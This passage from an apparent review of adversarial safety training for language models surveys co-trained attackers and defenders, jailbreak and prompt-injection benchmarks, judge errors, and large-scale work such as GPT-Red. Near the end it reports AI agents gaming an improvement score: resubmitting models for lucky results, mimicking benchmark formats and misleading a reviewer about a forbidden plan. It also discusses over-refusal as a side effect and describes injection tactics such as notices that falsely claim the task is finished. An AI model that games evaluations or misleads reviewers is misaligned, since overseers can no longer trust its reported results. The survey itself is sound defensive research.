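The near-perfect defence rate may also hide over-refusal. The learner trained on refusals, and some attacks printed in the paper are simple moral questions that a good model should answer. Yun and colleagues found no loss on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests contain no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

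### What else makes the learner robust

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduced AdvGame in December 2025. AdvGame trains a separate attacker and learner at the same time. It also changes the failure reward so that the attacker has to make the learner treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless request as harmful. If any bad answer counted as a failure, the attacker could succeed by making the learner produce gibberish. A judge picks the better of two answers, which language models do more reliably than giving scores.

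The researchers changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered. The table shows how often attacks from three fixed collections succeeded against the learner, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
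| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of the models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the third row, the attacker rewrites requests but gets no reward for beating the learner, and the learner still became much safer. Adding the failure reward halved the remaining successful attacks on WildJailbreak and cut them by a third on DAN, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. So most of the improvement came from practising on rewritten requests with a good judge.

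Changing the judge or the averaging did more damage than removing the failure reward. In the full system, slowly changing averages of the two models generate the attacks and answers used for training, which smooths out sudden shifts. Without the averaging, training was less stable and the learner was less safe. The usefulness of a failure reward is therefore limited by how well the judge detects failures and how well training uses them.

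The fully trained learner also resisted attackers that adapt to their target. Success rates for two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45% and 49% to 7% and 10%. A third method, which searches for unreadable strings of characters, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. AdvGame's attacker writes natural language, so the learner had not trained on such strings.

AdvGame's training became erratic when GRPO replaced its original algorithm. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026) shows that GRPO can train stably, as every tested version of its system, AdvGRPO, did. AdvGRPO scores several qualities separately, including the harmfulness of the learner's answers and their helpfulness on innocent requests, and puts each score on a common scale before combining them. The attacker and learner take turns training for ten steps each.

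Training against a stronger attacker made the learner safer but somewhat less useful. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the original 7-billion-parameter learner 86% of the time. After co-training, the figure was 32% with an attacker of the same size and 21% with one twice as large. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the learner answered fell from 99% to 96% with the same-size attacker and to 89% with the larger one. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. This comparison used only one run per setting.

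*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench but does worse on DAN, where 24% of attacks succeeded against its best learner. The comparison is rough, because the two papers used different judges and their figures for the same untrained model differ by up to 16 points. The researchers suspect that AdvGRPO did worse on DAN partly because their attacker settled on a few ways of presenting every request, which gave the learner little practice with anything else. They stop training once the attacker's success rate levels off, because further rounds could overfit the learner to those few attacks.

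The researchers also tried two ways of making the attacker's word choice less predictable, this time against a fixed learner. One raised the diversity score from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered attack success from 84% to 73%, while the other changed neither. When the researchers read the attacks, they found much the same ideas in new wording. Randomness in the wording doesn't change which ideas are rewarded, and they suggest rewarding new strategies directly instead.

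### When failure and progress rewards agree

A failure reward depends on how often an attack works, while a progress reward would depend on how much training reduces that rate. The two lead to similar choices when training quickly fixes whatever the attacker finds. Suppose one kind of attack on the shop's agent works 80% of the time and another 60%. If training can cut the first kind's success rate to 5%, both rewards are higher for the first kind. After that training, the failure reward is higher for the second kind. If training can fix that too, the attacker moves on again, which is how Active Attacks gets its sequence of attacks from easy to hard.

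But suppose training only lowers the second kind from 60% to 55%. A progress reward would fall to 0.05, and the attacker would shift to attacks that taught the learner more. The failure reward would stay at 0.55, and the attacker would keep sending an attack that taught the learner almost nothing. Similarly, well over half of the attacks from Tava's co-trained attacker still worked after 12 rounds of learner training. A judge that wrongly rejects good answers causes the same problem.

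A failure reward has an advantage when the learner forgets. If an old attack starts working again, its reward rises, which reinforces the attacker for returning to it, much as a robot rewarded for absolute progress returns to a lost skill. But the attacker must still be able to write the old attack. An attacker that begins five out of six attacks with the same four words is unlikely to produce a very different one that has started working again.

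Co-training also doesn't account for changes that the attacks don't test, such as over-refusal. A measured-gain reward can detect over-refusal if its reference set includes harmless requests. Adding harmless requests to the game, as Self-RedTeam and AdvGame do, only partly replaces this check. When AdvGame trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the model answered still fell from 99% to 70%, although it answered slightly more of the harmless requests in another test.

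## Safety training that adds coverage, replay or a curriculum

Several recent safety-training systems keep the failure reward and add something to correct its weaknesses. Some give the attacker a bonus for unfamiliar kinds of attack, while others replay old attacks, check the judge or change the order in which the learner sees its examples. Most of these additions reduce only one of the three risks (narrowing, unlearnable examples and gaps in coverage).

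### A bonus for empty cells

DACE, which Yu and colleagues released in November 2026, uses the grid of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack described earlier. The styles come from Rainbow Teaming, an earlier system that filled a grid by mutating old attacks but kept the target model fixed. The categories come from a standard safety taxonomy, leaving out two. One of the two was sexual content, where the judge wrongly flagged too many harmless prompts. Dropping it kept those errors out of training but left a deliberate gap in coverage.

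The attacker first studies about 40,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which teach it to name a category and a style and then rewrite a request to match. Ten rounds of co-training follow, each with these steps:

1. The attacker receives harmful and harmless requests. It writes four versions of each and names a cell of the grid for every version.
2. The learner responds, and a judge model, Qwen3Guard, assesses the response. An attack based on a harmful request succeeds if the response is unsafe, and one based on a harmless request succeeds if the learner refuses.
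3. The attacker trains on the failure reward, a reward for correct formatting and a coverage bonus.
4. The program adds successful attacks to an archive.
5. The learner trains on a mixture of 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive.

The coverage bonus depends on how evenly the archive fills the grid, measured by entropy:

bonus = entropy gained by adding this attack ÷ the most that any cell would gain

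Negative values count as 0. Suppose the grid had only four cells and the archive held ten attacks, with an entropy of 0.898.

| Attacks already in the cell | Entropy after adding one | Gain | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.860 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 0.019 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.097 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1.121 | 0.223 | 1 |

The division keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive grows. With a hundred attacks in the same proportions, the gain for the empty cell would be only 0.047, but its bonus would still be 1.

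The program halves the bonus if the attack fails. Failed attacks don't enter the archive, so a cell where no attack works stays empty, and attempts there earn half the bonus indefinitely. The failure reward draws the attacker back towards cells where it can succeed, but the bonus alone can't distinguish a neglected cell from one where no attack can work.

The attacker could also cheat by naming an empty cell but writing its usual attack. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a separate classifier. It agreed with the attacker's label for about 95% of attacks, and the agreement rate did not decline during training.

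### What DACE's results depend on

Yu and colleagues compared DACE with Self-RedTeam, the self-play system from the previous section, and with MAGIC, which alternates between training an attacker and a separate learner, without a coverage bonus or replay. The table shows how often harmful prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, as scored by three judges.

| Learner | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | GPT-4o |
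|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards during DACE's training, and it measured near-zero failure rates for DACE. The other two judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o, found almost four times as many failures. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates are an artefact of using the same judge for training and testing. DACE's lead over MAGIC also depends on the judge, ranging from 21 points with WildGuard to half a point with GPT-4o. The ranking is more reliable, since DACE beat MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons using these two independent judges.

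Tests with automated attackers that search for weaknesses provide better evidence. With GPT-4o as the judge, attacks succeeded less often against DACE than against MAGIC in every test on three models, by an average of 4 to 11 points. The strongest attacker still succeeded 43% of the time against DACE's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 55% for MAGIC. Attacks spread over several turns, which the grid doesn't cover, succeeded on 79% of requests against DACE and 85% against MAGIC.

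The coverage bonus reduced narrowing. At the end of training, successful attacks occupied every cell of the grid with the bonus, compared with about 35% of the grid without it. DACE's attacker also succeeded 68% of the time on average against four models it had not encountered in training. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 14% of the time by the end of its training, less often than an untrained attacker.

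DACE's attacks reached many more cells than MAGIC's but were still concentrated on some of them. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks reached 88% of cells and MAGIC's reached 46%, but the normalised entropies were almost the same, at 0.72 for DACE and 0.71 for MAGIC.

The bonus's contribution to safety is less certain. Removing it raised WildJailbreak's success rate from 6.8% to 15.0%, but this was a single run scored by the judge used in training. Giving MAGIC the grid without the bonus made almost no difference (19.8% to 19.3%), so a list of strategies isn't enough unless the attacker is rewarded for using it.

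### Finding strategies that nobody listed

A fixed grid can't reward a strategy that its designers left out. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its list of strategies from the attacks. It deals with indirect prompt injection, such as the text planted in the shop's returns policy.

They first tested whether a more successful attacker produces a more robust agent. They trained two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 tasks, then trained agents on all the attacks that had worked. The table, which also includes their own attacker, shows the share of training tasks on which each attacker succeeded at least once against Qwen3-4B. It then shows how often the most successful of three unfamiliar kinds of attack worked against the trained agents on 40 tasks from another benchmark.

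| Source of attacks | Training tasks beaten | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Llama, reinforcement learning | Qwen, supervised | Llama, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 69% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 71% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer's, but training on them produced a less robust agent in three of the four comparisons. Each of the 40 test tasks is worth 2.5 points, so only the 20-point gap is large. The results are good evidence that a higher attack success rate doesn't necessarily make the agent more robust, but weak evidence that it makes the agent less robust.

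Both older attackers encouraged variety, but only in wording. PISmith encouraged less predictable word choice. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that differed in their text, but reported that their attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences while repeating the same strategy.

PIPETTE's bonus works as follows:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses.
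2. The program finds a small set of recurring strategies that can be combined to reproduce these descriptions.
3. When a new attack succeeds, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the known strategies explain it. The program converts this to a score from 0 to 1.
4. The attacker's bonus is 1 minus that score. Failed attacks get no bonus.
5. The program rebuilds the list at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies, so the attacker gains little by returning to them.

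Suppose the list already includes the tactic of pretending that the agent has finished its task. Another planted notice that uses it might get a rating of 5 and a bonus of 0. A notice disguised as an item on the agent's to-do list might get a rating of 2, which converts to 0.25 and gives a bonus of 0.75.

Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the most robust in all four comparisons. PIPETTE supplied about 16% more attacks than PISmith for Qwen, but PISmith's larger collection gave it no advantage over RL-Hammer, so variety is a more likely explanation for the robustness than quantity. The strategies PIPETTE found also explained unfamiliar attacks better, scoring about 0.60 on Qwen compared with 0.20 for RL-Hammer. This score is less independent than the robustness results because PIPETTE's attacker was trained on the same kind of rating.

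PIPETTE's list still omits any strategy that works only on the hardened agent, because its attacker trains against the original agent. DACE's co-training can find such strategies, but only within its grid.

By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* that co-training is enough, because their self-play system produced varied attacks without a diversity bonus. But they measured variety by overlap in wording. MAGIC's attacks also looked reasonably varied by that kind of measure, yet they missed more than half of DACE's grid, so the self-play result doesn't show that the attack strategies varied.

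### Remembering old attacks

Even an attacker that covers every cell may not return to an old attack at the moment the learner forgets how to resist it. DACE therefore keeps two counts for every attack in the archive: tests in which it succeeded and tests in which it failed. Its estimated threat is:

threat = (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures)

A new attack enters with one success and a threat of 0.67. A safe test lowers this to 0.5, and a second safe test lowers it to 0.4, which is below the removal threshold of 0.45. A test is safe only if all four of the learner's sampled answers are safe. If each answer has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the attack succeeds in 34% of tests.

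Both counts shrink by 10% every round, so old results matter less and the estimate drifts back towards 0.5. To choose attacks for replay, the program draws a random value for each attack from its range of plausible threat values and selects the 32 attacks with the highest draws. The range is wide for attacks with few recent tests, so they may be selected even if their estimated threat is modest.

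Without replay, attacks from around step 100 succeeded 24.5% of the time against the learner at the end of training, compared with 7.3% with replay. The test attacks came from each run's own archive, so the learner with replay had probably trained on some of them. The comparison shows that replay preserves resistance to stored attacks, but it doesn't measure how well that resistance extends to other attacks. Replay had little effect on the attacker's coverage, which reached 99% of the grid without replay. Replaying attacks requires generating about 25% more text per round.

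Wang and colleagues proposed a simpler method, reflective replay, in January 2026. Their single model plays attacker and defender, and the program stores its failures in both roles. These include harmful goals for which it couldn't write a working attack. It then replays the items with the highest priority:

priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

Here n is the number of times the program has replayed the item, N is the number of stored items, and c sets how strongly the program favours items it has rarely replayed. Once the model's reward on an item passes a threshold, the program removes it.

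Replay lowered one automated attacker's success rate from 5.5% to 2.4% against the trained Qwen model, and from 5.0% to 2.2% against Llama. The priority rule helped less consistently. On a Mistral model, the version without it did slightly better against three of six attacks. The figures need some caution because one result for the full system is 5.1% in one table and 10.1% in another.

Replay can make unlearnable examples more harmful. If the judge wrongly marks every answer to a prompt as unsafe, DACE's estimated threat for that prompt stays high and reflective replay never removes it, so both programs could keep selecting it until training ends. Prioritizing attacks on which the learner's success rate has recently changed would avoid this, but it would also neglect real attacks that training has not yet fixed.

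### When the attacker fools the judge

A generator rewarded for failures gains as much from the judge's mistakes as from the learner's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* when they trained an attacker only on the judge's score. Some of the attacker's prompts drew answers that the judge scored as harmful but that no longer had much to do with the original request.

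Earlier systems dealt with this by comparing the learner's answer with the request and discarding mismatches. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues moved the check forward, to compare the attacker's prompt with the request instead:

reward = the judge's score if the prompt is similar enough to the request, otherwise 0

The judge scores an unsafe answer 1, a controversial one 0.5 and a safe one 0. The program can reject an unsuitable prompt before the learner uses any compute to answer it.

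This early gating removes one source of invalid examples, but it does not catch prompts that stay on topic and get a good answer that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. It could also worsen coverage, because a real attacker may disguise a request so thoroughly that it fails the similarity check, and the gate would then give no reward for an attack that works.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues), which first appeared in April 2026, addresses the judge's errors directly. It has two judges. A reward model supplies the scores used to train the learner, and a separate language model checks answers while the system searches for failures.

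The attacker assembles each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The program tests the learner on the prompt and checks how the reward model scores the harmful answers. What happens next depends on which model failed:

- If only the reward model was fooled, the example goes into its training data.
- If only the learner failed, the prompt goes into the learner's training data.
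- If both failed, the example is used to repair both.

Liang and colleagues repair the reward model before training the learner, since a faulty reward model would keep rewarding harmful answers. The program adapts its attacks by raising the sampling weights of a successful prompt's components, without training the attacker. The increase is larger when the answer is more harmful and the reward model scores it higher. For example, an answer with the maximum harmfulness score of 5 and a reward-model score of 20 multiplies the weights by 1.3. A cap prevents any single component from dominating the sampling.

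ARES raised the share of safe responses from a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 79% to 97% on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and from 75% to 95% on HarmBench. Training the learner on 3,000 of the attacks without repairing the reward model raised the share to only 86% on HarmBench. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 examples, so the repair probably helped.

The share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% in the first search to 4.3% in the second. Liang and colleagues take this as proof that the repair was comprehensive, but both searches used the same kinds of topics, personas, goals and tactics. ARES could have fixed nearly all the failures those searches could find while leaving the model vulnerable to other attacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ARES isn't designed to stop attacks that use strings of unreadable characters.

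The language model used as a judge to find the reward model's errors can also be wrong. Three security researchers labelled 100 of its cases and agreed with all its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A 4% error rate is tolerable in a random sample of attacks, but an attacker trained extensively against that judge could make the errors much more common.

### Harmless requests and over-refusal

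A learner can satisfy any of these judges by refusing too many requests. Zhang and colleagues found that training their defence only on harmful requests could lead it to produce the same refusal-inducing text whatever the input. They therefore mixed in mathematics questions and rewarded correct answers. This rules out refusing everything, but mathematics questions look nothing like attacks, so a model could answer them correctly and still refuse any innocent question about medicines or locks.

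DACE's attacker, like Self-RedTeam's, creates harder cases by making harmless requests look suspicious. As scored by the judge used in training, the Qwen model answered 99% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests both before and after training, while a Llama model's share fell from 99% to 96%.

The effect of harmless examples is clearest in ARES. When Liang and colleagues removed the data meant to prevent over-refusal, the learner refused 19% of harmless requests on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, up from 10%. The learner's safety score on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%, so a developer who looked only at safety would have preferred the version trained without that data.

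Wang and colleagues' system trained only on harmful goals. Their Qwen model refused 25% of safe requests on OR-Bench, compared with 30% to 36% for four other defences. They don't report the model's refusal rate before training, so we can't tell how many of those refusals the training caused. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

For an agent, refusing is usually the wrong response to a planted instruction, since the user still needs an answer. When He and colleagues trained a Llama agent on PIPETTE's attacks by having it imitate recorded good actions, the share of clean tasks it completed fell from 40% to 30%. With their own training method, the share was 41%. That method compares how likely each word of a response is when the agent is told to ignore the planted text and when it is told to obey it, then rewards the words that better fit the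 instruction to ignore it. Training can therefore discourage the hijacked part of a response without discouraging the useful part.

With the full PIPETTE system, a larger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters still completed fewer user tasks. Under the stronger of two automated attackers, the share completed fell from 97.5% to 90%, while the attack success rate fell from 70% to 5%.

### Ordering safety data by difficulty

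A curriculum leaves the examples alone and changes when the learner sees them. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested this in May 2026 with direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They measured the difficulty of each pair by how closely the untrained model's own answer resembled the two alternatives:

margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

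If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

The program sorts all the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three stages. Within each stage, it starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones more and more slowly. At the end of a stage, the trained model becomes the new reference, and further training discourages the model from moving away from it.

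The researchers started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards had been removed, and trained each one three times. On average, compared with standard training, the curriculum reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points and lowered the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak by 16.5 points. It matched standard training while using 75% of the data, and caused almost no over-refusal. These averages don't separate the benefit of the ordering from that of updating the reference model.

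Better ordering can help a learner get more from its examples, but it can't add a missing kind of attack or remove faulty examples. Kumar and colleagues found many faulty examples in two widely used datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "preferred" only meant the safer of two answers, and a judge model classified 82% of the preferred answers as unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because people had often rejected them for being unhelpful. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

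The filtering matters for the curriculum as well as for the labels. A model without safeguards tends to give harmful answers, so its answers would already seem to match a pair whose labels were reversed. The program would rank that pair as easy and use it early in training.

### How close these methods come to rewarding progress

None of these systems rewards an attacker for the learner's measured improvement on attacks held back from training. DACE and PIPETTE reward success and novelty, ARES favours components that have worked before, and the curriculum ranks pairs by difficulty before training begins. A new strategy may well teach the learner more than a familiar one, but the attacker gets its bonus whether or not the learner improves. The failure-mode bandit for classifiers did use measured gain, but its figures are too unreliable to show whether rewarding improvement works.

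PIPETTE comes closest to a measured-gain reward, because He and colleagues compare attackers by how robust an agent becomes after training on their attacks. To use this comparison as a reward, they would have to train a copy of the agent on each batch of attacks, as SOAR does with its batches of problems, and test the copy on other attacks and on ordinary tasks.

The 40 test tasks are far too few to detect a 2-point improvement from an attack success rate of around 30%, which would take about 4,200 tasks per measurement. The automated attackers in PIPETTE's tests make up to 250 attempts per task, so each measurement could require a million runs of the agent. A stored set of held-out attacks would need much less computation, but the learner might improve on those attacks while remaining vulnerable to an attacker that adapts.

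## What AI developers report from large-scale use

Most of the safety-training experiments described so far used small open models, but two reports from 2026 describe work on a much larger scale. OpenAI rewarded its attacker, GPT-Red, only for successful attacks. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme had AI agents invent ways to fix unsafe behaviour, and scored each attempt by how much it improved a model. Neither team tried the other's reward, so the reports don't show which is better, but they show what each reward can achieve and where it goes wrong.

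### How GPT-Red earns its reward

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model, and they call this the largest documented safety-training run.

In each episode, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making an agent leak simulated private data, and one place to put its text, usually a single tool result or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version, which is the only one that counts. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the defender did. Even an untrained attacker succeeded more often by revising drafts this way than by making the same number of independent attempts.

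GPT-Red earns its reward for a prompt injection if the attack achieves the goal and obeys the restrictions, such as a length limit or a required format. Programs and language models check whether it obeys them. When the goal is to get harmful advice in a conversation, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

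Two other rules prevent easy wins in these conversations. The program rejects any attack that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation or similar reworking, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

This is a failure reward with strict validity conditions and no bonus for variety. The conditions did not remove every faulty example. Wallace and colleagues note that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguities in an instruction or in the program that checked it, so a reasonable answer could count as a failure. They don't report how many training examples this affected.

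### Many defenders instead of one

A smaller experiment trained a single attacker and defender together. The attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. As with Active Attacks, simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones later.

Wallace and colleagues used the same set-up to train defenders against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that kept training through self-play. They then tested the defenders on direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Training the attacker therefore helped, but the experiment can't show that rewarding it for the defender's failures was the best choice.

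The researchers also tried training only the attacker. It improved mainly against the defender it trained on and did worse against others. It was also more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. This fits Self-RedTeam's results, where attacks on a fixed learner were much less varied, but OpenAI published no figures for its own experiment.

In preliminary runs with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks even when both sides were trained. Adding many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness.

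Suppose, for example, that one kind of attack succeeds 90% of the time against defender A and 10% against defender B, and another kind does the reverse. An attacker that always uses the same kind succeeds half the time on average. An attacker that works out which defender it is facing and then picks the right kind succeeds 90% of the time, so the failure reward now favours variety without a separate bonus.

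In one demonstration, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight defenders. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders. Because the defenders never changed, the variety in its attacks must have come from the differences between them, not co-training. If all the defenders share a weakness, however, the attacker can exploit it every time and has no incentive to find other attacks.

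### Which attacks GPT-5.6 trained on

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its products more robust. After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, a production model. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker that was already trained, rather than one that adapted to it throughout training.

To test how well this training generalised, Wallace and colleagues sorted attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best.

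A model can evidently learn to resist strong attacks by practising on weaker ones. This suggests that a model doesn't always need to train on the most successful attacks, but nobody trained a version on the stronger half of the attacks to see whether it would do better.

In an earlier system, OpenAI had done the opposite and given priority in training to attacks that still worked against its agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that targets the agent in the Atlas browser, which can read a user's email and act on websites. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, based on whether its attacks succeeded. It then retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users.

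The attacks on Atlas also helped OpenAI improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. A reward based only on the learner's improvement would give the attacker no credit for this. OpenAI's account is evidence that developers use failure-driven training in real products, but it includes no figures for how much more robust the agent became, so readers can't tell from it how well the training works.

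### How robust GPT-5.6 became

In their announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

Attacks hidden in documents, websites and tool results worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites OpenAI's August update, which gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the chance that a real attacker breaks in. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with a 3.77% chance of success, would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

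On a replica of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human contestants broke it in 13%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same setting, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The improvement is large but smaller than a drop from 84% to 4%, because the first figure counts scenarios and the second counts attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the contest's human-written attacks, after a person corrected one grading error, but the contestants had not been able to adapt their attacks to it.

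It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, and OpenAI reported no results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had also trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Comparing GPT-5.6 with those models could therefore understate the effect of this kind of training.

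OpenAI also chose which tests to publish. Five of the six direct-injection tests on which it compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 used attacks from its own attackers. OpenAI says in the announcement that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that the model did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests, but it gives no figures for either claim. The omission matters because over-refusal has been a common side effect in smaller experiments.

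### Agents scored on improvement

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe the system from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, released in August 2026. It tackles ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spend up to 48 hours trying to fix a small open model. They repeat these steps:

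1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the team's results.
2. It proposes a training method and the data to go with it, and describes both in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code. It rejects methods that use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
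5. A separate program scores the trained model and adds the result to the leaderboard.

Each kind of behaviour has three to five benchmarks. As in the tutoring experiment, a method's score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With three benchmarks, a method that closed 90%, 80% and 0% of the gaps would score 0, while one that closed half of each gap would score 50%. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions.

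This measured-gain reward is coarser than SOAR's because it scores a complete method, including the examples, the learning algorithm and all its settings, rather than a batch of problems. The agents use the score to decide what to try next, but it doesn't update their parameters.

Chen and colleagues report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). It was 79% for prompt injection and 67% for jailbreaks. Each figure is the highest of many noisy scores, often around 150 of them, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

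The held-out tests are more reliable. For each kind of behaviour, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For example, the prompt-injection agents worked on text tasks, while their hidden benchmark tested an agent that used tools. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which another model improvises conversations.

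The best methods also beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven problems those ideas covered. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a score or revising them, so much of the agents' advantage may come from feedback.

Higher leaderboard scores did not always mean much better behaviour. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A mid-leaderboard method lowered this to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The researchers audited only four methods for each problem, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that much of the later competition improved leaderboard scores more than the model's behaviour.

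### When the score leaves something out

The gain a developer measures depends heavily on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. Three larger teams were each scored on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods also brought almost no average improvement on other tests.

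Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise the score. On HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Another experiment used Petri to score a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of bad behaviour together. After a week, the best acceptable method scored 22 out of 100. The highest-scoring method reached 48 and did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without a separate limit on over-refusal, the search would have selected a much less useful model.

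In the main experiments, all ten winning methods made the model worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They passed despite the limits on such damage because the test was too small to reliably distinguish drops of this size from chance. A reward based on measured gains does not penalize harm smaller than its measurement error.

### How the agents gamed the score

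Some agents took advantage of that error. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The benchmarks had about 200 questions on average, so chance alone could typically move a result by up to 3.5 points. The agents had discovered for themselves the weakness that the theory predicts in progress rewards.

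Ten attempts involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None became a final result. The low rate is encouraging, but the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the score might try much harder.

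### Narrowing in the choice of methods

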